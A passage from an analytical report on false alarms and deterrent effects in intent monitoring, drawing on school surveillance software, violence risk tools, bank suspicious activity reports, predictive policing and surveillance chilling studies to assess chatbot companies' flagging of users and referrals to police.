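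The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on how adults respond. A counsellor in the same district said that even false alarms give her a chance to meet students she doesn't know. In Tennessee, however, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican wrote "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's" in a chat. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her mother, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". The school and the police did choose the response, but a company that sells alerts to schools should expect some of them to overreact.

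In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those students may have been in real danger, but the figures don't show how many of the 72 needed an involuntary examination. A lawyer told Lurye that these examinations can be traumatic.

Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If so, those detections may well have justified hundreds of pointless alerts about homework. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, but EFF, a digital rights group, points out that Gaggle designed the measure itself. To check the claim, researchers would need to know what happened to similar students whom nobody was monitoring.

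### Tools that predict violence

Psychiatrists and prison staff have for decades tried to predict who will become violent with structured tools, which often take a team of professionals many hours to complete. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 73 samples covering about 24,800 people in 13 countries. The tools for violence gave a moderate or high risk rating to 92% of the people who later became violent and 64% of those who did not.

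About 41% of the people the tools flagged went on to commit violence, compared with 32% of everyone in a typical sample. If the same tools screened a billion people with a base rate of one in a million, they would flag 640 million innocent people, and only about one flag in 700,000 would be correct.

This comparison is a little unfair, because nobody designed these tools to find one person in a million. Counting only the high-risk group as flagged reduces false positives but misses more of the people who become violent. The tools were better at identifying people who were safe, as 91% of those they rated low risk did not become violent. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using the tools alone to decide on detention or release.

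Later reviews are not much more encouraging. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of people leaving secure hospitals. For the four tools with enough good data on violent reoffending, the average AUC was between 0.64 and 0.72, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Precision ranged from 30% to 74% in the few studies that reported it. The review rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias.

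Machine learning has produced higher scores, but the evidence behind them is weak. In *Machine learning for violence prediction*, Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025) examined 40 models from 38 studies. Reported AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, but only three studies tested a model on data from elsewhere, and 31 studies had a high risk of bias. In the two studies of extremism, 1,420 of the 2,328 people (61%) had the outcome the model was meant to predict. High precision is easy to achieve at that base rate, so these studies offer little evidence about screening the public.

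Only eight of the 38 studies reported calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match what actually happens. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use a threshold. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 people an 8% risk of violence, about eight of them will become violent. A model can rank people well and still be badly calibrated, in which case comparing its 8% with a 1% threshold means very little.

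A chatbot monitor has one advantage over these tools, because users may tell the chatbot what they plan to do. That could make the monitor far better at identifying some people who plan harm, but it doesn't help identify those who never mention their plans.

### Bank reports of suspicious activity

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks must file suspicious activity reports on transactions that look criminal. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. As in the example, most banks start with many alerts, and staff decide which ones to pass on.

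The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 large banks. In 2017, the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, roughly one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, the police followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. If that share held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 led to an inquiry. The share of alerts that were correct could be higher or lower, because the police can use a report without contacting the bank, and an inquiry can clear the customer. The institute represents large banks, which would like to file fewer reports.

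FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) makes suspicious activity reports look more useful. Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million of them that year. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with links to these reports or to the reports banks must file on large cash transactions. In 88.6% of new cases at the US tax authority's criminal investigation arm, a main suspect already appeared in such filings, but only 11.7% of investigations began with one. So the filings seem to help more with investigating existing suspects than with finding new ones.

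*28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that about 275 investigations began this way. The comparison in the title is misleading because most of the 28.7 million filings were routine reports of large cash transactions, which don't require any suspicion. The 275 is also a projection from earlier years and covers only the tax authority. Counting only the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, the tax authority still opened just one investigation for about every 17,000 reports.

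The true precision is still unknown more than fifty years after the law passed. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that the US government had no comprehensive data on the outcomes of its money laundering investigations. FinCEN surveyed law enforcement agencies about their satisfaction with its services, but only 2% to 10% responded. According to TaxLive, the police agency Europol found that European authorities investigated only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports further, a share that had barely changed since 2006.

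Banks have a strong incentive to report too much. The Bank Policy Institute's general counsel told Congress in *Testimony of John Court* (2026) that banks face penalties for accidentally failing to report something, so they file many reports of little value. He said pressure from bank examiners also leads banks to label ordinary customers high risk and close their accounts. He was speaking for the banks, but the government partly agrees. In *Opening Statement of Andrea Gacki* (2026), FinCEN's director said she did not want banks spending time and money on reports of little or no value to the police. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed rules that would put more weight on effectiveness than on technical compliance.

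An AI company could easily end up in the same position. If a missed attack brings lawsuits and bad publicity while a false alarm does it almost no harm, the company will lower its threshold for flagging people, regardless of which error does more harm to everyone else.

### What companies publish about errors

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports that from January to June 2026, governments made 620 requests for user data without chat content, 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI also sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation material in that period. Neither the page nor the company's April account of how it reviews flags gives error rates. The page also has no figures for violence alarms, successful appeals or violence referrals.

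The number of reports doesn't show how accurate they were. If OpenAI sends the police 200 names, all or none of those people might have been planning an attack. To estimate precision, outsiders would need to know how many alarms there were, how many alarms reviewers dismissed and what later happened in the remaining cases.

Lurye found that school software companies also closely guard their false alarm rates, so the public learns them only when a school keeps its own records. The Lawrence figures came from a public records request, which would not work against a private AI company.

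New state laws may produce more numbers without showing how many people are wrongly flagged. According to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, nearly a dozen US states require companion chatbot companies to detect suicidal users and refer them to help, and most of these laws also require total referral counts. Hanson knows of no highly accurate method for predicting suicide or self-harm at this scale outside clinical settings. In one test, a user who wondered about death, but "not how or when it would happen", got a philosophical answer with no crisis resources, so a referral count would not include that user.

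### When false alarms are worth it

A missed attack can kill dozens of people, while a wrongly flagged user may lose only a few details from an answer. On this view, the fact that most alarms are false is a poor reason to ignore one, because giving a thousand vague answers seems much less harmful than missing one chance to stop a massacre.

This argument holds for cautious answers, provided they sometimes prevent an attack. It can also hold when a school counsellor has a friendly talk with a student about a worrying essay. It is much less convincing when the same alarm leads to an arrest or a forced hospital stay, and it fails if the intervention prevents nothing, however terrible the attack would be.

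False alarms can also lead to deaths by diverting attention from real threats. In the example, 10,891 cases remain after review. If the police have time for only 1,000 visits and cannot tell which cases are more serious, they will reach about 82 of the 891 planners. Flagging more people would not help unless someone could sort the extra cases.

A company could use a much narrower alarm for severe responses. Suppose one planner in ten tells the chatbot the target, the weapon and the date, while only one in ten million other users writes anything similar. An alarm for those details would flag 100 planners and about 100 innocent people, so its precision would be 50%. That easily justifies a police visit, even if a visit would stop only one planner in a hundred from attacking. But the alarm would miss the other 900 planners.

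OpenAI has made its criteria for referrals more flexible because a dangerous user may never mention the target, means or timing. This will probably catch some planners whom narrower criteria would miss, but it will probably also lead to many more referrals of innocent people, unless OpenAI's reviewers are very good at telling them apart from real planners.

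## What happened when police acted on predictions?

American police departments acted on computer predictions of crime for much of the 2010s, a practice known as predictive policing. Some systems predicted places, such as a block where a burglary was likely during the next shift. Others listed people whom the police expected to commit crimes or be shot. An officer sent to a named person's house arrives with a suspect in mind, whereas a prediction about a place may only lead an officer to park on a street corner for twenty minutes.

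### Predicting places

The best-known trials took place in Los Angeles between November 2011 and January 2013. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, tested a program that treats crimes a little like earthquakes, which often set off aftershocks nearby. It divides the city into squares of 150 by 150 metres and estimates the rate of crime in each one at time *t* as

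λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω exp(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here μ is the square's long-run background rate, and the sum covers earlier crimes there, at times *t*ᵢ. Each crime raises the forecast for a while, and ω sets how quickly the increase fades. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off. A square can therefore rank high because it has had many crimes over the past year or a few in the past week.

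Each day, the program and a human crime analyst separately marked the map squares where they expected burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, usually 20 for each 12-hour shift. A random draw then decided which map the officers would get. The maps looked the same, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. They chose how much of their spare time to spend in the marked squares. The trial covered a combined 510 days of patrols across three police divisions.

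The program predicted crime better than the analyst did. In the Southwest division, the program's squares contained 4.7% of crimes on days when officers used the analyst's map, and the analyst's squares contained 2.1% on days when officers used the program's map. Random squares would have contained about 1%. The program's squares covered only about 1.3% of the division's land, and more than 95% of crimes happened outside them.

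It is much less clear whether the program reduced crime. Mohler and colleagues estimated that average patrols in the program's squares prevented 4.3 crimes a week in each division, or 7.4%, compared with no patrols there. The estimate for the analyst's squares was about half as large. Both that estimate and the gap between the two could easily have been due to chance. The 7.4% also comes from comparing days with more and less patrol time, and patrol time was not randomised. Officers have more spare time on quiet days, so low crime may have caused some of the extra patrolling.

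In the Foothill division, officers used the program's map on 62 days and the analyst's map on another 62. There were 346 crimes on the program's days and 347 on the analyst's. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but they provide little evidence of a large one. Two of the seven researchers had founded PredPol, the company that sold the program, and five held stock in it.

An experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, which the non-profit research institute RAND evaluated in 2014, also found no clear benefit. The police paired six similar districts and randomly chose one from each pair to use a statistical model. The model estimated each small block's chance of at least one property crime over the next month, and maps highlighted the riskiest blocks. The other three districts sent patrols to places where property crimes had recently clustered. Both groups had money for overtime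 patrols, so the experiment tested whether predictions worked better than ordinary crime maps.

Over seven months in 2012, property crime did not fall significantly more in the districts that used the model, but with only six districts, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The districts also used the predictions differently, because the monthly meetings meant to agree on a strategy never happened. Two districts under one commander put in far more hours per district than the third, and their property crime fell 35% relative to their comparison districts in the first four months. The improvement disappeared as the overtime hours dwindled. The extra patrols may have mattered more than the model used to direct them.

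According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), police in Plainfield, New Jersey, paid $20,500 for their first year of software from Geolitica (called PredPol until 2021) but hardly used it. Police patrols therefore had little chance to prevent the predicted crimes, which made Plainfield a good place to test the predictions. Reporters checked 23,631 predictions from February to December 2018 against crime reports. They counted a prediction as correct if the right type of crime happened in the right area during the right shift. Fewer than 100 were correct, a success rate below 0.5%.

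The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) gives success rates of 0.6% for predictions of robberies and serious assaults and 0.1% for burglaries. The rates are low partly because the software made about 80 predictions a day in a city with roughly one crime a day of the predicted types. Even if each of the 336 crimes in the analysis had matched exactly one prediction, the success rate would have been only 1.4%. The software predicted 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%, which The Markup considered only slightly better than throwing darts at a map.

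### Listing people

In March 2013, Chicago's police department gave its district commanders the Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people at high risk of gun violence. The first version came from a program that predicted who would be murdered. For each person, the program counted the homicide victims among people arrested with them, and among people arrested with those people. Police headquarters then adjusted the list.

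Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated this first version for RAND in *Predictions put into practice*. Some people had scores similar to those of people on the list but had not made it themselves, partly because each district had its own quota. The researchers compared the two groups over the following year, giving more weight to the unlisted people who most resembled the listed ones in age, arrests and other respects.

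Being on the list made no significant difference to whether someone was shot or killed. Homicides in the city had begun falling before the list existed and were still falling. Listed people were 2.88 times as likely as a matched group to be arrested for a shooting, but this estimate is uncertain because it is based on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group.

Police told the researchers that they had considered people on the list as possible suspects after a shooting. If so, the list may have helped police catch people who had shot someone, and Saunders and colleagues suggest that it may have improved justice in this way. But it could also have drawn suspicion to innocent people because their friends had been murdered. Arrest figures don't show which happened more often.

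The program was good at finding people in unusual danger. Three of the 426 people on its list were killed within a year, a rate 233 times that of the average Chicago resident. But they were only three of the city's 405 homicide victims, and more than 99% of the people on the list survived. A chatbot user whose risk of committing violence was hundreds of times the normal level would probably be harmless too.

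Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names. Most told officers to contact the people on the list, and officers did so more often than they contacted the comparison group. One district more usefully sent a commander and a charity representative to warn people that they were at risk of being killed. But the list did not distinguish possible victims, who might want that visit, from possible gunmen, who might need a different one.

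Later versions covered far more people. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that almost 400,000 people had a score in July 2018. Anyone arrested in the four years before the calculation, even for a minor offence, received one, while someone who had been shot but never arrested did not. The scores counted arrests that had not led to a conviction. They were not updated from August 2016 until January 2019, so a person who had stayed out of trouble during that time could still have an old score.

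Officers often misunderstood the scores. One district commander believed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department had confirmed only 16.3% as members. Scores appeared in arrest reports and reached prosecutors, and police used them to choose people for targeted raids, as KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reported. Nobody evaluated versions two to five. The department ended the programme in November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the models.

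In Pasco County, Florida, the police response was much harsher. The sheriff's office used a simple algorithm to list "prolific offenders", and deputies repeatedly visited them and their families. They knocked on doors at night and looked for reasons to arrest or fine people, such as long grass or a missing house number. One former deputy described the instruction as "Make their lives miserable until they move or sue." *Targeted* (McGrory and Bedi, 2020) found that the programme had targeted almost 1,000 people in five years. At least one in ten was 17 or younger, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *How a Florida Sheriff harasses families*.

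A separate programme labelled school students as at risk. According to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program That Targeted Students*, a student could be labelled for getting one D grade in a semester, missing school three or four times in a quarter, or being the victim of certain crimes. A student who had been assaulted could therefore attract police attention because of someone else's actions.

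The sheriff's office denied that any of this was predictive policing. According to Insurance Journal (2021), the office said that a person's criminal history guided the offender programme and that both programmes served the community. The office also pointed to falling property crime, but the Tampa Bay Times found that property crime had fallen across Florida (*Read the Pasco Sheriff’s Office response to our investigation*), so the local decline is weak evidence that the visits worked.

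Four residents sued in March 2021. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*, the judge dismissed their equal protection claim the following year, but the rest of the case continued. The sheriff settled in December 2024, just before trial. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), written for the law firm that represented the residents, reports that the sheriff admitted violating their rights to family association, due process and freedom from unreasonable searches. He promised never to restart the programme. The residents received $105,000, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*.

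Documents from the lawsuit suggest that the harassment was deliberate. In one email, a deputy wrote that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison". A more accurate algorithm would not have prevented this, because deputies would still have harassed the families of real offenders.

### When patrols confirm the forecast

Predictions can also affect the records that police later use to judge those predictions. Suppose two neighbourhoods, Northside and Southside, each have 1,000 drug offences a month. Police record only the offences they come across. Because they used to patrol Northside more, their records show 60 offences there and 40 in Southside. The department has 100 patrols a month, and each finds one offence wherever it goes.

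If the department divides its patrols in proportion to the records, it sends 60 to Northside and 40 to Southside. They find 60 offences and 40 offences, so the forecast looks exactly right. The police never discover that the neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime. If the department instead sends every patrol to whichever neighbourhood has more recorded crime, the records become steadily more lopsided:

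| Month | Total recorded in Northside | Total recorded in Southside | Northside's share of records | Northside's true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 160 | 40 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 260 | 40 | 87% | 50% |
| 3 | 360 | 40 | 90% | 50% |

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California, and compared its targets with estimates of drug use based on a national survey. Drug use was roughly equal across racial groups, but the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. The researchers then simulated officers finding 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and its forecasts for those places rose further. The simulation shows how predictions could reinforce themselves through policing, but not that this happened in Oakland.

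*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) models predictive policing as an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for one of two neighbourhoods, and the police draw a ball to decide where to patrol. If they find a crime there, they put the ball back with another of the same colour. When one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime than the other, nearly all the patrols eventually go there. To correct this, the paper suggests ignoring some of the crimes that patrols discover, and more of them in places where the police were more likely to go.

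The effect should be much weaker for burglary and car theft, the crimes in the Los Angeles trials, because victims usually report them whether or not an officer is nearby. If patrols also deter burglars, they will lower recorded crime and, with it, the next forecast. In the Southwest division, the share of crimes in the program's squares was 3.9% when officers patrolled them and 4.7% when they did not. Runaway feedback would have made the share higher with patrols, although the difference is small enough to be chance.

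Arrest data also show little sign of feedback. Officers in Los Angeles made more arrests in the places the algorithm flagged, but no more than the higher crime there would explain. The Markup found that in 11 other police departments, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same on days with and without a prediction. This does not rule out a slower effect, because the forecasts often covered the same places, and a neighbourhood could receive extra patrols for years without any difference from one day to the next. In Los Angeles, 62% of the program's squares were still on the map a month later.

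Lists of people could create a similar loop. In Chicago, listing someone led to more police contact. That could lead to more arrests, which would raise the person's score in later versions of the program. But Saunders and colleagues found good evidence only of the extra contact. They found no significant increase in arrests overall. The risk of a loop was probably greater in Pasco, where deputies looked for reasons to arrest people and the office said it relied on criminal history.

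### Newer rules and projects

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Profiling means evaluating someone by automated processing of their personal data, such as their debts or where they live. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

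The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. A police force could argue that the ban doesn't cover a list like Pasco's because the list also relied on criminal records and officers' judgement, although an old conviction is a poor reason to suspect someone of planning a new crime. Forecasts about places generally fall outside the ban because they do not assess individuals.

The distinction between profiling and facts is useful for chatbots, whether or not the ban applies to a company that monitors its own users. If a user writes that they will attack a particular school tomorrow, that statement is a fact about them, though they may not mean it. A risk score based on the user's age, slang and late-night chatting is much closer to profiling.

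Britain has continued to work on predicting both who will commit crimes and where they will happen. In April 2025, the civil liberties group Statewatch revealed that the Ministry of Justice had been developing a way to predict who might commit murder, using police and government data on at least 100,000 people. The ministry, which had originally called the work the Homicide Prediction Project, said it was for research only and used data on people with at least one conviction to study the risk of serious violence by people on probation. Statewatch said the project's documents indicated that it also used data on people without convictions, which the ministry denied. In August 2025, the government announced plans for a map, due by 2030, that would predict where crime was likely to happen.

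A tool for people on probation at least covers a group the state already supervises, but starting with a narrow group gives little assurance about later use. Chicago's list grew from 426 people to almost 400,000 scores in about five years.

### What carries over to chatbots

A chatbot monitor can have much better evidence than these systems had, because users sometimes state their plans. Chicago's first program rated people by what had happened to those they had been arrested with, and PredPol's software used no data about individuals. So the failures in Chicago and Pasco do not show that a monitor reading people's own words will fail.

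A misuse classifier may, however, learn from past enforcement, as the police programs did. Suppose a company trains one on the cases its reviewers upheld, and those reviewers had read only conversations that an older monitor flagged. If the older monitor often flagged the slang of drill, a style of rap with violent lyrics, reviewers would find some real violations among those conversations but miss any in the conversations they never opened. The new classifier could then learn to treat the slang itself as a warning sign and flag even more people who use it.

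The company could detect this by having reviewers read a random sample of conversations that no monitor had flagged. If violations were just as common there, the slang would be a poor warning sign. But staff would have to read the private conversations of people nobody suspects. Removing names would help, although people often reveal who they are in what they write.

It is also harder to check a monitor's inference about someone's intent than a burglary forecast. The police can check a burglary forecast the next day, because most victims will know they were burgled and many will report it. A company that bans a user over a suspected plan usually loses sight of that user. Plainfield's police ignored their software's predictions, which made a fair test possible, but a company can hardly ignore a credible threat to test its monitor.

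Companies could still copy part of the Los Angeles design for milder responses. When a flag is borderline, a company could randomly choose between giving a cautious answer and asking about the user's purpose. It could then compare how many users in each group went on to ask for help with violence and how many gave up on a legitimate task. Attacks are too rare for such a trial to show whether either response prevents them, but it could show which one leads fewer users to give up on legitimate tasks for the same reduction in harmful help.

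The company would also have to use the flags only for the purpose it had tested. In Chicago, police used predictions about who might be murdered to find suspects. The company could similarly use a note that leads ChatGPT to answer a distressed user more carefully as a reason to ban that user or call the police.

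## Does monitoring for intent deter lawful use?

Monitoring probably deters some lawful use, but nobody has measured how much it deters chatbot users. The best evidence comes from studies of what people read, searched for and were willing to say once they knew about surveillance. Researchers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech or inquiry because they fear being watched or punished. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave the leading account in 1978, and *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* summarises his view that the effect arises from fear, risk and uncertainty.

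A novelist who has read about OpenAI's referrals to the police might stop researching her gunman character and write a weaker chapter. She might instead take her questions to an unmonitored chatbot. That would be a small inconvenience for her, but someone planning a shooting can do the same. The most worrying case is a man who is frightened by his own violent thoughts but tells nobody because he fears being reported. The monitor may have made violence more likely by deterring him from seeking help.

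### Reading about terrorism after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013, newspapers published documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealing how much internet traffic it collected. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used that date to test whether people then avoided reading about terrorism. He chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terms the US government uses to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He then counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in all, and fitted the equation

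*Y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*D*ₜ + β₃*P*ₜ + εₜ

Here *Y*ₜ is the number of views in month *t*, *D*ₜ is 0 before the leaks and 1 afterwards, and *P*ₜ is the number of months since the leaks. The coefficient β₁ is the trend before the leaks, β₂ is the immediate change, and β₃ is the change in the trend. The error term εₜ is the variation that the rest of the equation doesn't explain.

Views immediately fell by more than 30%. Two wars in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas, so Penney repeated the calculation without it. Views then showed an immediate fall of just under 25%, and their trend changed from a rise of about 41,000 a month to a decline of about 26,000 a month.

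Traffic to the whole of English Wikipedia also dropped by about 15% that June, leaving roughly 10 percentage points that a chilling effect could explain. Penney also compared the 30 most sensitive articles with articles on related but harmless subjects. Views of the sensitive articles fell by about 26%, while views of articles on infrastructure, such as "Bridge", fell by 2%. The results for articles about security agencies are harder to interpret because views fell by 19% in one calculation and by 7% in another, which corrected for the fact that each month's traffic tends to resemble the previous month's.

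There was probably some chilling effect, but its size is very uncertain. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have drawn extra readers to articles about terrorism just before the leaks, which would make the later fall look larger. Penney also could not tell whether people read the same information on another site.

The change in Google searches was smaller. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) compared search volumes in eleven countries before and after the leaks, using 282 terms that independent raters had scored for sensitivity. Penney gives the fall in sensitive searches as 5%, although one version of Marthews and Tucker's paper put it at about 10% for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called it "a wild exaggeration" to claim, as one tweet had, that Americans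 had stopped searching for forbidden words. According to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*, the dip also lasted only a few months, whereas the Wikipedia articles Penney studied were still losing readers a year later.

### Experiments on being watched

Experiments can separate the effect of surveillance from the effect of the news, though they usually measure what people say they would do. The communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded about half of 255 Americans, chosen at random, that the NSA monitors people online. She then showed all of them a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes on Islamic State. The reminder alone made no difference to how willing they were to comment on the post or share it. But Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reported that among people who supported or tolerated surveillance, those who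 held the minority opinion were less willing to speak out if they had been reminded. With so few participants, an effect that appears only in certain groups could easily be due to chance.

Her 2023 experiment is more relevant to chatbots. She showed 540 Americans website notices about either data collection or content moderation. Both notices provoked negative feelings, but only the data collection notice made people hold back. If chatbot users react similarly, a refusal may deter them less than the knowledge that staff might read their chats. OpenAI's blanket refusal to reconstruct past attacks may annoy the novelist, but it gives her no reason to think anyone suspects her.

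In the most careful experiment, Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 people in Switzerland 19 short news articles over six weeks in autumn 2023 (*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*). Each article came in two versions, one of them about digital tracking, and participants were randomly assigned one. For example, a person might read about a new abortion ban or about women who deleted period-tracking apps because of it. Participants then said how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on the topic. Some tasks also tested behaviour by asking participants to search for information and paste in a link, or to answer a personal question.

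After reading about tracking, people's comfort with sharing opinions fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds of being comfortable searching fell by 13%, and the odds of answering the personal question fell by 23%. These effects are small, and it isn't clear that a feeling of being watched caused them, because that feeling rose by only 0.04 points. Reading that a period tracker could be used against women may put people off discussing abortion for other reasons. On the other hand, participants said in later discussions that they held back less in the study than in everyday life because they trusted the university running it.

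Surveys suggest much larger effects. About a third of Americans who had heard of the Snowden leaks told the Pew Research Center that they had changed their phone or internet habits, and 13% said they avoided certain terms online, according to Strategic Study India (2016). People may exaggerate how cautious they are, but they may also have formed habits that a six-week experiment would miss. Findings also differ on who is most affected. In Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017), Penney reported stronger effects among women and younger people, while Festic and colleagues found no consistent difference by age or sex.

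### What people tell chatbots

There is little direct evidence about chatbots. Recent studies rely on questions about people's attitudes or imagined situations, and none compares what the same people type before and after learning that a company may report them.

*LLMs for health* (2026) found that people who saw greater risks in health chatbots were less willing to tell them personal things, though willingness was more strongly linked to perceived benefits. The link with risk is only a correlation, and it may arise because people who dislike sharing personal details notice more risks. In *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg asked 157 people to judge descriptions of research projects involving chatbot conversations, deliberately varying the conditions. People were less willing to take part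 if more outsiders could see the data or the researchers would keep it longer. Surprisingly, they were more willing if the conversations would help train a model. They may mind another person reading their words more than a machine learning from them, but joining a study is quite different from asking ChatGPT for help.

Many people confide in chatbots. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), and 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT anyway, and over a third their finances.

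This could mean that monitoring doesn't bother them much, or that they don't know about it. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026 found that only 25% knew that the authorities can subpoena AI chats. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and has an interest in such findings, but companies do little to remind users that others may read their chats. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) found that every provider reserves the right to have staff read conversations, but only Google's Gemini warns users about this on screen. If many users are unaware of the monitoring, its chilling effect could grow as more arrests make the news.

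OpenAI could measure this by showing randomly chosen users a prominent notice that staff may read flagged chats, then comparing how many lawful questions about violence or mental health they and other users ask. Comparing the months before and after its October announcement would be less informative because ChatGPT also began giving vaguer answers on weapons and past attacks, so people may ask fewer such questions because the answers are less useful.

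### When therapists must warn

Therapists faced a similar problem after California's *Tarasoff* ruling, which led many American states to require or allow them to warn people a patient had threatened. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) that laws requiring a warning raised the homicide rate by 5%, or 0.4 killings per 100,000 people. In a state of ten million, that would mean about 40 more killings a year.

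Because states adopted different laws at different times, Edwards could use a fixed-effects model, which compares the change in a state's homicide rate after it passes a law with the change over the same years in states that did not. The model removes differences between states that stay constant, such as one state always having been more violent than another. To explain the result, Edwards suggests that some patients gave up treatment that would have kept them from violence because they knew their therapist might have to break confidentiality.

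A fixed-effects model cannot control for other changes that happened in the same states at the same time. Many states passed these laws in the 1980s and early 1990s, when the crack cocaine trade was driving up homicide far more in some places than in others. Edwards reports that his result holds up under different specifications and falsification tests, which makes a coincidence less likely. The laws are also hard to classify because courts have read them inconsistently, and some have decided cases without mentioning the relevant statute. A therapist's actual duty may therefore have differed from the written one.

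The effect is also surprisingly large. If one killing in ten were committed by someone whom therapy might have reached, those killings would have to increase by half to raise the overall rate by 5% on their own. That is possible, but it seems a lot to attribute to a rule that many patients have probably never heard of. Psychotherapy also survived, despite early predictions that the ruling would ruin it.

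The homicide figures do not show that patients stayed away from therapy, either. Therapists may have stopped asking about violence, or avoided patients who seemed dangerous, so that they would not incur a duty to warn. If so, a chatbot that ends conversations when a user seems fixated on violence could do similar harm without deterring anyone from using it.

The estimate is too uncertain to apply to AI companies, but the mechanism is plausible. Suppose that talking prevents violence by a share *t* of the people who confide violent thoughts, and that reporting prevents it by a further share *r*. If a share *d* stop confiding because of the reporting, and get no help elsewhere, reporting reduces violence only when

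(1 − *d*)(*t* + *r*) > *t*, that is, when *r* > *td*/(1 − *d*)

If one person in ten is deterred, reporting has to prevent at least a ninth as much violence as talking does, and if half are deterred, at least as much. Nobody knows any of these numbers for chatbots, and talking could prevent almost no violence if chatbots are poor at calming violent people.

People with suicidal thoughts may be especially sensitive to the risk of being reported. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people with recent mental health problems. Their most common reason for turning to AI was that they saw downsides to telling another person, rather than that they could not get care. A chatbot that might alert a relative or the police brings back some of those downsides. OpenAI's trusted contact feature reduces them by letting users choose the person in advance, but a police referral gives users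 no such choice.

These users are not always worse off when they stop using a chatbot. In the same survey, people who had thought about suicide in the past year reported more exposure to chatbot behaviour that could facilitate harm, and more reliance on the chatbot. Someone who gives up a harmful chatbot is better off if they phone a friend instead, but may not be if they talk to nobody.

### Moving to services that do not report

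A common objection to monitoring is that dangerous people will use services that don't report them. Anyone with a good enough computer can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and run it without a company monitoring its use. DuckDuckGo offers anonymous access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and promises never to spy on chats. Those models are still trained to refuse some requests, so switching to an anonymous service helps a user avoid the company's records more than its refusals.

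Some evidence suggests that surveillance makes people switch services. Rosso and colleagues (2020) found that traffic to DuckDuckGo's search engine rose strongly from June 2013, according to a review by Festic and colleagues. But the new visitors may have been ordinary people who value their privacy, and many may have kept using Google too. The figures don't show whether people planning violence switched.

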